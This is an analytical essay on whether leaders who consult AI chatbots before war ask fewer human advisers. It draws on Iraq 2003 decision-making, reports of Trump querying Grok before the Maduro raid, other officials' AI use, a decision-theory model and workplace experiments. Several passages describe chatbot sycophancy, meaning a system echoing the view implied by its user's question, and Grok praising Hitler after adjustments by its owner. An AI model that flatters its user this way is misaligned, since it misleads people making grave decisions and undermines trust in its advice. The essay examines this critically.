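# AI consultation and the narrowing of leaders' advisory circles before war

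## What do advisers do for a leader deciding on war?

Before deciding on war, heads of government usually consult ministers, generals, intelligence chiefs, lawyers and personal aides. The people a leader actually consults, whatever offices they hold, form that leader's advisory circle. Leaders can now also consult an AI system, which answers fluently within seconds, at any hour. Advisory circles could shrink as a result, and smaller circles could lead to more wars.

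The claim is that a leader who gets an answer about a crisis from an AI system will then consult fewer people. With fewer people involved, the leader would meet fewer objections and delays, and would therefore use force sooner or more often. These objections and delays are usually called friction, which means anything between having an idea and giving the order that takes time or makes someone answer an objection.

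Each step in the argument that AI consultation narrows a leader's circle and makes war more likely can fail. A leader may use AI for speeches but never for decisions about war. The AI's answers may send the leader to the defence ministry with better questions, so that more people have a say. The advisers who drop out may be the ones who wanted to fight, or the AI may raise an objection that no colleague dared to make. Delay may not prevent war, since armies use it to move troops forward, and a leader who has already decided can sit through a month of meetings without changing his mind. The narrowing may also come first. A leader who has already shut out the foreign ministry may turn to AI because nobody else is left to ask, and taking the AI away would not bring the diplomats back.

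### Cabinets, security councils and the interagency process

The US Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the president on how foreign, domestic and military policy fit together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), people use the name for three things: the president's formal meeting with cabinet-level officials, the staff who serve it, and the interagency process, in which departments discuss a question and settle their disagreements.

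In theory, options flow up this system and decisions flow down, as the Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* puts it. A proposal to strike another country would start in a Policy Coordination Committee, where NSC staff chair a meeting of officials at about the rank of assistant secretary. Committees at this level gather the departments' views, evaluate options and work out the resources and steps each would need, as CFR Education's *Dispute in the East China Sea in 2016 (NSC)* explains to students. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-in-commands, checks that work. The cabinet secretaries then meet without the president as the Principals Committee, normally with the national security adviser in the chair. They settle what they can and send the rest to the president.

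*Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (Trump, 2025), issued on the first day of Donald Trump's second term, ordered the NSC staff, which his administration later cut, to "consider a full range of views and options" and to report officials' differences to him accurately. Its voting rule gives an objector some power. The principals reach consensus only if every voting member present supports the same option or formally abstains, and a single formal nonconcurrence can send the matter up to the full NSC. But the rule counts only those present, and the national security adviser draws up the attendance list and can keep it short for reasons that include "the need for secrecy on sensitive matters." Because plans for an attack are highly sensitive, the rule protects dissent least when a leader is deciding on war.

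In Britain, the Cabinet advises the prime minister, who sits in it alongside the chancellor of the exchequer, the ministers who head the departments and a few others. Under collective responsibility, ministers may argue freely in private, but once the Cabinet has decided, they must all defend the decision or resign. Under the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the official guide to these conventions, decisions to take military action normally go to the full Cabinet, although no fixed rule requires it. Smaller committees do most of the detailed work. In May 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2026), the British National Security Council included the defence secretary and the attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser. A separate committee on the response to events in the Middle East listed neither as a member. The list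 shows who may attend without asking, but it doesn't record who came.

British Cabinet procedure has built-in delays. Ministers should receive papers on the Friday before a Cabinet meeting, or 48 hours before a committee meeting. A minister who seeks agreement by letter should normally allow colleagues six working days to reply. Papers must set out the risks of a proposal as well as its benefits, and the Cabinet Secretariat may refuse one that does not.

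American and British leaders have wide freedom to bypass their formal advisory bodies. Each president shapes the National Security Council as he sees fit and makes the final decision, and the British prime minister decides who sits on each committee. The Belfer Center notes that small groups often replaced full committee meetings under Joe Biden, and that the Trump administration's Signal chat about the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, was probably one such group. The Institute for Government's *Cabinet* reports a general view that the Cabinet rubber-stamps what a few key ministers have already decided. Small advisory circles are common even without AI, so it is hard to infer an AI system's influence from the size of a meeting.

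### Five things advisers supply

Advisers give a leader information, options, and legal clearance, challenge the leader's thinking, and provide the consent and labour needed to carry out an order. An AI system that produces text can imitate the information and options fairly well, but it cannot supply consent.

An AI system can inform a leader as an adviser would, up to a point. It can condense a thousand pages of cables into one, or explain the history of a border dispute to a leader who is embarrassed to ask. But it works only from what people have written down and let it read, so it may be unable to recover the doubts that the drafters left out, which matter a great deal before a war. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation under Sir John Chilcot into the 2003 invasion, found that the government had publicly used intelligence in a way that conveyed certainty and left out its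 limitations. Thornton's *Chilcot report*, a commentary on the findings, describes a related failure inside government. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, should have made clear to the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the evidence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Someone who had worked on those assessments could have told Blair so in a sentence, but an AI system would have had only the finished text.

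Options are harder for an AI system to provide, because Trump's order calls for a "broad menu of operationally feasible options" and AI is much better at breadth than at feasibility. Whether an air force can keep up a campaign for three weeks depends on spare parts, crews and foreign bases, and the people who know about these things work in the departments. But departments also leave gaps that an AI system could fill. On 2 April 2002, shortly before Blair met President George W. Bush in Texas, there was a presentation on the military options for Iraq at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Nobody from the Foreign Office attended, and the participants did not explore the political and legal implications of a war. An AI system could have drafted a page on those implications that afternoon, which would have been better than nothing even if the page was mediocre.

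Anyone can tell an AI system to make the best case against an invasion, and it will, whereas a minister may keep quiet to protect a career. But the leader has to want the argument, and many systems tend to agree with whoever is using them, which researchers call sycophancy. If the leader ignores the system's answer, it cannot force a vote or resign. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who sat in Blair's Cabinet, resigned on 17 March 2003 and gave Parliament his reasons. His objection did not stop the war, but it did the government some political damage.

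Legal clearance depends on who gives it. In March 2003 Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave written advice on whether an invasion of Iraq would be lawful. According to Chilcot's statement on the Iraq Inquiry, as printed in The Spectator, the military and the civil service both asked for more clarity. Goldsmith then advised that the "better view" was that a secure legal basis existed, on balance, without a further UN resolution. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, told the Inquiry that the attorney general's role was to determine whether the government could consider the merits of military action at all. An AI system could draft an opinion much like Goldsmith's, but it would be of little use to a commander worried about prosecution, who needs the opinion to come from the official responsible for giving it. Legal advice does not always restrain leaders, and in this case Goldsmith's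 second answer allowed the invasion to go ahead.

Advisers also provide consent and labour. British ministers have to see that their departments carry out what the Cabinet decides, and they, not the prime minister, generally hold the legal and financial powers to do it. A prime minister who decides without consulting colleagues will therefore still need many of them to carry out the decision, though by then the discussion is mostly about how to do it. An American president, who commands the armed forces and has the last word in the executive branch, needs less agreement from his cabinet, but he still needs staff officers, pilots and usually allies. AI systems can take over some of the labour, such as drafting plans and briefing papers. But officials often find out that a leader is considering a strike because someone asks them for a paper on it. If they are no longer asked, an official who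 would have objected may hear too late.

### Not asking, asking and ignoring, asking those who agree

People who say that a leader "didn't listen" before a war may mean any of three things. The leader may have bypassed the people who would normally be consulted, overruled them after hearing their objections, or consulted only people who already agreed. Britain's decisions before the Iraq war include examples of the first two and a disputed example of the third.

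On 28 July 2002, Blair sent Bush a note containing the words "I will be with you, whatever". Only officials in the prime minister's office saw it beforehand. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, received a copy afterwards, but the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, did not. The Iraq Inquiry thought both should have had the chance to comment on the draft.

Blair handled the terrorist threat differently. The JIC warned repeatedly, including in an assessment of 10 February 2003, that an attack on Iraq would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. Blair later wrote that he knew of this assessment but thought it would be "completely wrong" to back down because of terrorism. He may have judged badly, but another adviser giving the same warning would have told him nothing new.

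It is less clear whether Blair also picked people who agreed with him. He took most of the pre-war decisions with Straw, Hoon or both, joined at times by his own officials, the intelligence chiefs and the head of the armed forces. The Inquiry thought that including the chancellor, the deputy prime minister or Cook could have brought some challenge. Lord Turnbull, then the country's most senior civil servant, defended the group as "a professional forum" with the right people in it, apart from the possible omission of Clare Short, the international development secretary. He also said Blair generally liked to move fast and did not want to spend much time on conflict resolution. A leader who picks advisers for speed can end up with agreement anyway, since the people who slow a meeting down are often the ones who object.

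An AI system affects these cases differently. A leader can bypass a minister by asking the AI system instead. AI does little to explain why a leader overrules an adviser, because the leader has already heard the objection, though it might supply arguments for dismissing it. It can also replace the like-minded friend, because users can reword a question until they get the answer they want.

An outsider can't tell from the number of meetings alone whether a leader's advisers debated a war. Iraq came up at 26 Cabinet meetings between 28 February 2002 and 17 March 2003, and Blair told the Inquiry that the Cabinet had discussed it "again and again". The Inquiry found that the Cabinet had substantive discussions of the policy at only five of those meetings. It found no substantive discussion of the military options until the last one, on 17 March, when the decision was almost made.

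The most serious error of 2003 fits none of the three descriptions. Neither the JIC nor the policy officials examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or programmes, so Blair could have consulted all of them without hearing it. Even Cook, who looked at the same information and concluded that war was not urgent, told Parliament that Iraq probably still had biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions. Consulting more advisers might have produced a better argument about timing, but they would probably have shared the false belief that Iraq still had such weapons.

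In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis defined groupthink as the way people think in a close-knit group when their striving for unanimity overrides their motivation to assess the alternatives realistically (reproduced by EBSCO). He drew the idea largely from the advisory groups of four American presidents, including John F. Kennedy's, which approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961.

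The evidence for Janis's model is mixed. Simply Psychology cites an analysis of the Challenger space shuttle disaster that found several of his symptoms but not the close-knit group that he thought produced them. Groupthink also fits the Iraq weapons question only loosely, since people can share a mistaken belief without any pressure to agree. Leaders are commonly advised to avoid groupthink by withholding their own opinion until others have spoken, and this fits the experience of Jeremy Hunt, who served under David Cameron and Theresa May. He recalled that Cabinet meetings were more interesting under May, because ministers often did not know what she believed. Under Cameron, once his chancellor, George Osborne, had spoken, "the matter was broadly over". The same advice applies to a leader typing a question to an AI system, which is likely to return the answer the leader prefers if the wording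 reveals it.

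## Have leaders consulted AI systems on matters of state?

Several heads of government and senior officials have used AI systems in their official work, and a few have said so openly. A few weeks before he sent American forces to seize the president of Venezuela, Donald Trump reportedly asked an AI chatbot how Venezuelans would react. This is the best-documented case before a use of force. There is fairly good evidence that leaders consult AI systems, but hardly any that a leader skipped a human adviser as a result.

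### Trump, Grok and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

In December 2025, seven months after leaving the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk met secretly with Trump in the Oval Office. Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. According to Eric Cortellessa's TIME profile "What Trump Has Built" (1 October 2026), Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro (passage reprinted in Goddard 2026, *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*). An official who was present told TIME that Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would likely celebrate.

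On 3 January 2026 American forces took Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, from Caracas to New York, according to RTVI's *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok* ("Before Capturing Maduro, Trump Met with Musk and Consulted Grok"), a Russian summary of the TIME article. People celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking that Grok was "ingenious".

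All of this comes from people TIME did not name, and the question and answer rest on one official's account. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that TIME printed no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. There is no public transcript. Someone recalling a long session ten months later would probably remember the gist of an answer and forget its qualifications, so Grok may have attached warnings that nobody passed on. Trump's exact wording is also unknown, which matters because Grok may have shaped its answer to please him.

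TIME's passage does not establish that Grok's answer decided anything. The Spanish news agency EFE, in a report carried by Romania's Antena 3 as *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*, noted that nothing in the article indicated that Grok had recommended the capture. By December, Trump had been ordering missile strikes for months on Venezuelan boats that he accused of carrying drugs. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) adds that tensions in that period also included a maritime blockade and the designation of Maduro's government as a terrorist organisation. Officials were also drafting plans for a transition in case Trump chose to remove Maduro, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg's *След тайна среща с Мъск*, which says it is unclear where the Musk meeting falls in that month's escalation. Trump may have wanted reassurance about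 a decision he had nearly made, or he may have been trying out a chatbot in front of its owner.

Trump's question was also narrow. He asked for a forecast of public feeling, and the report does not mention him asking whether a raid would be lawful, whether it would work or who would govern afterwards. Maduro was widely known to be unpopular, so a Venezuela specialist at the State Department would very likely have given the same forecast, and might also have raised the questions Trump had not asked. Power passed to Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's former vice-president. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) reports that nine months later Venezuelans had still not had the chance to vote in free and fair elections. Trump regards the operation as a success and cited it to TIME as proof that American power gets results.

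The passage also doesn't say that anyone was left out. It places Trump, Musk and at least one official in the room. It doesn't say whether the Central Intelligence Agency or the State Department had already given Trump their own forecasts, or whether he asked for them later. If they gave him forecasts, Grok's answer added to theirs. If nobody in government ever answered the question, this would be a case of bypass.

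Musk's presence complicates the case further. He held no government post at the time, yet he got hours with the president shortly before a military operation, along with a product his own company had built and could alter. He was an addition to the advisory circle, but not the foreign minister or general one would hope to see there.

It is unclear when Trump began to admire Grok. *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*, a Ukrainian summary from 24tv.ua, reports that he left the meeting with Musk already convinced that Grok was a work of genius. In EFE's version, he was impressed after the celebrations matched Grok's forecast, and the order of TIME's sentences favours that reading. If so, his high opinion of Grok came too late to affect the Venezuela decision, but it could have affected later ones, including the war with Iran. A correct answer to an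 easy question is a poor reason to trust a system on a hard one, though people do come to trust both machines and colleagues that way.

### What the retellings added

Other outlets retold the story in stronger terms within a day, and some of the most quotable evidence that AI is displacing Trump's advisers comes from these retellings. Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) had a headline about insiders terrified that they had been replaced. According to the article, close advisers are alarmed at the weight Trump gives to Grok, and an aide said Trump ignored some polling because his use of Grok had already made up his mind.

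The polling was about AI itself. Aides had shown Trump surveys by his pollster Tony Fabrizio that found widespread fear of lost jobs, rising costs and technology slipping out of human control. One aide said Trump "really just didn't seem to care". In both Raw Story and 24tv.ua's summary, the remark about how hard he is to convince appears in the same passage, where the aide explains that Trump is used to causing outrage and then watching people crawl back to him. Neither 24tv.ua nor Bot Mutiny ties his indifference to Grok's answers. An aide's complaint that the president won't listen on AI policy is evidence that he overrules his advisers, but little evidence that a chatbot has replaced any of them.

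Retellings also exaggerated the Venezuela exchange. Tomazin opens by saying that Trump spent hours asking about Venezuelans' reaction, but in TIME's account he spent the hours on his presidency and legacy, and the Maduro question came up along the way. Dnes.bg attributes to TIME the idea that Grok may have persuaded Trump to act, but TIME's passage does not go that far. An AFP report, published in The Korea Times as *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, is more careful and concludes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

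### The Raskin and Garcia letter

On 28 October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the episode. They told him to preserve every prompt that he and his staff had entered into AI chatbots for official business, together with the answers, and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They named Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity.

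The letter is more a question than an accusation. Raskin and Garcia asked "whether you have actually been soliciting advice" from Grok, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They relied on public reports of the December meeting, so the letter draws more attention to the TIME account but does not independently confirm it.

Congress is the only body the two Democrats explicitly accused Trump of bypassing. They wrote that he had "consulted Grok—but not Congress" on the Venezuela deployment, circumventing Congress's power to declare war. Common Dreams' *Democrats Ask Trump* quotes the passage at length. The constitutional complaint may well be right, but it would be just as strong if Trump had never used a chatbot. Nobody has suggested that he would have gone to Congress if Grok had been unavailable. In the passages that news outlets quoted, the two Democrats name no cabinet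 secretary, general or intelligence chief whom Trump failed to ask.

They also worried about security and influence. They argued that commercial chatbots might expose sensitive information and that the president's use of them "exposes the country to malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties". They pointed to July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler, and blamed adjustments that Musk had made. At least for the study of advisory circles, this point is stronger than the one about Congress, because a president who asks Grok is also relying indirectly on whoever tunes it. Human advisers have interests too, but their colleagues usually know what those interests are and can challenge their advice.

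According to IBTimes UK, the briefing was to cover ten areas. Most concern data handling: how long the White House keeps chatbot material, whether vendors can read it or train models on it, and what staff may enter. One is a description of Trump's own chatbot use, including any use in front of outsiders such as Musk. Of the requests in the press reports, that one is the closest to a question about who was present when he used a chatbot.

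In response, a White House official told Politico that "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. In that reply, the official neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with Grok. It is also unclear what the administration thinks the law requires, because the Justice Department issued an opinion in April 2026 that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. The House Democrats' Litigation Task Force has criticised that opinion.

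There is no public sign that the White House had given the briefing by 11 November. Democrats were in the minority and could not compel one, but they then won majorities in Congress. UNN's *Congress members demand that Trump preserve correspondence with artificial intelligence*, a Ukrainian agency's digest of the Politico story, reported that Raskin and Garcia were expected to chair their two committees if that happened. As chairmen from January, they could issue subpoenas, but it is uncertain whether they will pursue the chatbot records. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Favorite Magazine Sticks the Knife in After Crushing Defeat* describes Democratic plans to aggressively investigate the administration and Trump's business interests, but does not mention Grok.

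### Leaders and officials who asked for themselves

Trump's session was a private query, in which an official questions a chatbot directly. Most of the other known examples are milder, and the officials themselves disclosed some of them.

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat quite often, if only for a second opinion. As examples, he mentioned asking what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. After criticism in Sweden, his spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the systems. Taken at his word, Kristersson was using AI to complement his advisers, and asking whether to think the opposite is a small version of the challenge that advisers are supposed to supply. But nobody outside his office can check whether the first opinion always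 came from a person.

In March 2025, New Scientist published the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. His department said that the tool did not replace the advice he routinely got from officials. Even if so, civil servants and press officers are employed partly to answer such questions. If Kyle's queries did replace some of their work, the stakes were tiny. The case is valuable mainly because Kyle's prompts are public, unlike Trump's.

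The South Korean case is much closer to a use of force. Newspapers there reported in March 2025 that police had examined the phone of Lee Kwang-woo, who ran the bodyguard division of the presidential security service. The data appeared to show him searching ChatGPT for martial law and the dissolution of the National Assembly at about 8.20 p.m. on 3 December 2024, roughly two hours before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Lee's side maintained that he had searched after the declaration and that the recorded time was wrong. Even if the police account is right, Lee was a subordinate, so the searches do not show what Yoon consulted. They do suggest one way AI could help to keep a circle small. An officer who asks a chatbot about dissolving parliament, instead of a government lawyer, can get an answer without alerting any colleague that something is planned.

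Commanders use chatbots as well. According to Business Insider, Major General William Taylor, then commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become close lately. He was interested in using AI to improve his own decisions and those of his soldiers. He did not say that he consulted his staff less.

### Use by staffs and armed forces

AI also reaches leaders indirectly, through the people who work for them. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the Maduro operation, though its exact role is unclear, according to Dnes.bg, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026. In June the head of the Pentagon's AI office said that the department had used Grok in the Iran war to help deploy forces and select targets, according to Antena 3. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House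 duo* lists civilian departments among Grok's users, including Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management.

Staff use of this kind has little bearing on whether leaders bypass their officials, because those officials still handle the work. It would mainly affect the quality of the information leaders receive. Raskin and Garcia cited two episodes. In one, an intelligence report based on a chatbot's output misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and the military prepared to intercept the vessel. They said this "could have easily precipitated a war with China". The other was an American strike on an Iranian school that killed 123 children, according to FedScoop. Reports questioned whether overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, but that link remains an allegation. Neither episode shows that Grok was involved.

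Both would be failures of the interagency process or the military chain of command with everyone still involved. A full meeting of well-briefed officials does not help much if they are all reading a summary with the same mistake. Britain's error over Iraq's weapons was similar.

### A seat at the cabinet table

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI a formal role in government. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The system was to analyse decisions as ministers made them and offer technical advice.

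A leader could secretly bypass ministers much less easily with an arrangement like this than with a chatbot on a phone, because ministers know the cabinet is consulting the system and can see and criticize its advice. The risk is that ministers gradually stop waiting for a ministry's paper if the system's analysis arrives first. The announcement described what the system would contribute and did not suggest that any human member would lose a seat or a say.

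Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a more distant danger. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he wondered what would happen if AI became so capable that an American president could do no better than follow a future ChatGPT's recommendation without really understanding it. The warning also promotes his company's product, but the worry is coherent. A leader could hand over a decision because the AI's advice had been good, even without flattery or error. None of the known cases comes close to this. According to the fullest account, Trump got a plausible answer to one question about public opinion.

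### Who was not asked

Nearly all of this evidence is about leaders' use of AI, and hardly any of it shows whom they did not consult. An official who watches a president type questions for hours can describe it to a reporter, but an official whom the president did not call may never learn that there was a question. Leaders who talk about their AI habits have no reason to add that they have stopped calling the foreign ministry. The prompts that Raskin and Garcia want preserved would show what Trump asked Grok and when. To find out whom he did not consult, researchers would also need call logs, meeting lists and briefing papers, and would have to compare these records with how he made decisions before he had a chatbot.

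Reporters can sometimes identify the officials a leader bypassed, as they did in one case that involved no AI advice. In May 2026 Trump scrapped a planned executive order on government review of AI models after a last-minute call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI. A White House team had spent months negotiating the order. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* names the officials who were caught off guard, among them Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Wiles and Bessent objected, and Trump later signed a slimmed-down version. They could object because they knew the order existed and soon learned who had talked Trump out of signing it.

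## Would a leader with an AI system ask fewer people?

A leader who can easily get advice from an AI system has less reason to consult people, even if he thinks as highly of them as before. A simple model shows why, and also when AI would lead him to consult more people. Workplace studies partly fit the prediction that he would consult fewer. Once staff have AI, a human partner adds less to their work, and some of them turn to colleagues less often. But security experts in a crisis exercise still wanted to hear from the human specialists at the table. None of these studies involved a head of government.

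### What an adviser is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much hearing it before deciding improves the decision, on average. Advice that could not change the decision has no value by this measure, however accurate it is. Asking for advice also takes time, and the adviser may leak the plan or raise objections that the leader does not want to deal with. A leader who takes all this into account consults an adviser only if the value of her information outweighs these drawbacks.

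Suppose a leader is considering a strike on another country. A successful strike is worth +100 to him, a failed one −100, and holding back 0. He thinks the strike has a 60% chance of working. With nobody to ask, he strikes, because in 100 such crises he would succeed 60 times and fail 40 times, for an average of +20 per crisis.

An adviser who is right 75% of the time would approve 45 of the 60 strikes that would work and 10 of the 40 that would fail. If he strikes only when she approves, those 45 successes and 10 failures give him an average of 35, so her advice adds 15. If the delay, the risk of leaks and the objections reduce his average by 10, he asks her and ends up with 25.

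Then he gets an AI system that he can ask without any downside. It is right as often as the adviser, and its mistakes are independent of hers. He asks it first. If it answers yes, he now thinks the strike has an 82% chance of working (45 out of 55), and he does not call the adviser because nothing she says can change his decision. Even if she said no, her answer and the system's would cancel out because they are equally reliable, and he would be back at 60%, which is still high enough for him to strike.

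If the system answers no, the chance of success falls to one in three and he plans to hold back. The adviser could change his mind, because her yes would cancel the system's no and bring him back to 60%. She would say yes in about 42% of these cases, and each time the strike would gain him 20 on average, so her advice is worth 8.3. That is less than the 10 he loses by asking her, so he does not call her this time either. With the AI system, he decides without her whichever way it answers, although her judgment is as good as before.

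The table gives the results for 100 such crises.

| Whom the leader asks | Strikes | Failed strikes | Average result | Average after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The adviser | 55 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| An accurate AI system | 55 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| An AI system that echoes him | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The adviser and an accurate AI system, every time | 74 | 18 | 39 | 29 |

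If the AI system is as good as he believes, the leader does better with it (35) than with the adviser (25). But he strikes just as often and fails just as often, so his gain is only the 10 he saves by not asking her. His country also gains if that 10 represents days of delay during which the enemy could prepare, but not if it is mostly the discomfort of hearing someone disagree.

The result is much worse if the system repeats the opinion implied by his question, which is one form of sycophancy. He leans towards striking, so it answers yes every time. He thinks his chances have risen to 82%, but they are still 60%. He strikes in all 100 crises, fails in 40 and averages 20. Without the system he would have called the adviser, and only 10 strikes would have failed. He could detect this by noticing that the system never answers no, since an accurate one would do so in 45 of 100 crises. But few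 leaders decide on war often enough to see the pattern.

A system that echoes the leader only some of the time causes a subtler problem. He saves 10 each time he doesn't call the adviser, so if he always trusts the system, it has to echo him in more than two-thirds of crises before he does worse than he would have done with her. Failed strikes increase well before that point, doubling from 10 to 20 if the system echoes him in one crisis out of three. A leader could therefore be satisfied, by his own accounting, with an AI system whose advice led him to start more failed wars.

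In the table's last row, more advice leads to more strikes. A leader who asks both the adviser and an accurate AI system strikes about 74 times, compared with 55 when he asks only one, because he was already inclined to strike and holds back only if both advise against it. His decisions are better on average, but more of his strikes fail. For a leader inclined to hold back, a second opinion could lead to fewer strikes.

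### When AI makes human advice worth more

An AI system substitutes for human advice if it lowers a leader's demand for that advice, and complements it if it raises the demand. Either can happen in the strike example. The adviser's value there is 100 times the gap between her accuracy and the leader's confidence in his current plan, or zero if his confidence is higher. At the start he was 60% sure and she was right 75% of the time, so her value was 15. After a yes from the system he was 82% sure, and her value fell to zero. After a no he was 67% sure that he should hold back, and her value was 8.3.

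AI reduces a leader's demand for advisers when it makes him more confident and increases it when it makes him doubt. Suppose a leader is 80% sure that the strike will work. He would not call the adviser, who is right only 75% of the time. If he first asks an accurate AI system and it answers no, his confidence drops to 57% and the adviser is now worth 17.9, so he calls her. He would otherwise have gone to war without asking anyone, and either the AI system or the adviser might now lead him to hold back.

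The same arithmetic can make a leader consult people selectively. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time. When the AI system recommends a strike, her advice is still worth nothing, because the leader is already 82% sure. When it recommends against one, her advice is worth 13.3, so he calls her. He would then consult her only when the system advised restraint, and she could change his decision only by talking him into the strike. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. An outsider who saw the call logs would take the calls as evidence that AI had not displaced the adviser, although she never hears about the strikes that the system approves.

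Economists have a more general version of this question. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) models a worker who divides effort between core work and managing a project with other people. AI makes the core work easier. The effect on project management depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the worker swaps one activity for the other. If it is above 1, the worker spends less effort on managing the project; if it is below 1, more; and if it is exactly 1, the same. For a leader, the core work would be forming his own view of a crisis, which AI makes much easier. The theory does not predict whether he would then talk to his ministers less or have more to discuss with them.

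In the strike example, advice is a forecast that anyone can supply. The example leaves out that a leader may also need advisers for legal clearance, consent and labour, even if he expects to learn little from them. It fits best early on, when he is still deciding and does not yet need anyone's approval.

### Secrecy becomes cheaper

Leaders often limit knowledge of a planned attack to a few people because they fear leaks, but they lose the expertise of everyone they exclude. AI reduces that loss. In the strike example, a leader without AI who excludes the adviser gives up information worth 15. A leader who has already asked an accurate AI system gives up only 3.75 on average, the difference between the value of both sources together and the value of the system alone. If he fears leaks as much as before, he will exclude more people.

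AI has the opposite effect on a leader who would have consulted no one anyway. Suppose he fears leaks so much that he puts the harm from asking the adviser at 20 and the value of her advice at 15. Without AI, he would not ask her, and he would strike in all 100 crises with a 60% chance of success each time. An accurate AI system would cut his strikes to 55 and his failed strikes from 40 to 10. AI may therefore give secretive leaders better information but lead others to become more secretive. Which effect matters more depends partly on how many leaders already decide alone.

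Asking an AI system also carries some risk of exposure, because its operator may keep a record of the questions. A leader who knows this may prefer to ask a trusted friend. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) expect the best-funded departments to build the most capable systems, and warn that a system built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere. A president who used the Defense Department's system to keep his plans from the departments could end up relying on the Pentagon's assumptions while believing he had left it out.

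Consulting an AI system helps a leader keep plans secret only when the leader needs general knowledge, such as how international law treats blockades. A leader who needs to know how many aircraft can fly on a given day still has to tell somebody why or give the system access to the data.

### What happened in offices

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble closely parallels the step in the model where a second opinion loses most of its value. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which ran from May to July 2024, and the published version covers 791 staff. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day developing a solution to a real problem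 in their own business unit, and expert judges scored the results without knowing who had produced them or how.

The researchers compared each group's scores with those of people who worked alone without AI. They measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores were spread. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A human partner therefore added 0.24 for someone without AI and about 0.02 for someone with it. The second figure was about 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for experience, seniority and similar factors. These estimates are imprecise, but with or without the adjustment, a partner added less for people who had AI.

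AI also provided some of the range of perspectives that people from different departments bring to a team. Research staff working without it tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. Generals and diplomats also tend to see problems through their own work, so a leader might hope to get both perspectives from an AI system. But the commercial staff's knowledge was probably widely written down, whereas diplomats are most useful for what they have recently heard in private from people such as foreign ministers.

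*The Cybernetic Teammate* also found that AI improved the ideas participants generated but did little for how well they selected among them, and the researchers conclude that human judgment keeps its value in selection. A decision about war is largely a selection among options, so a second person might be more useful there. Participants who used AI also reported more positive feelings than people who worked alone without it, which may matter more for a leader who dislikes consulting his ministers than for a company.

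The experiment does not show that anyone stopped asking colleagues, because the researchers decided who worked alone. Hoffmann and colleagues studied people who were free to choose. They followed 187,489 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. In June 2022 GitHub launched Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, and made it free for developers whose projects fell on one side of a cut-off in an internal ranking. Hoffmann's team compared developers just on either side of the cut-off, who should otherwise have been much alike.

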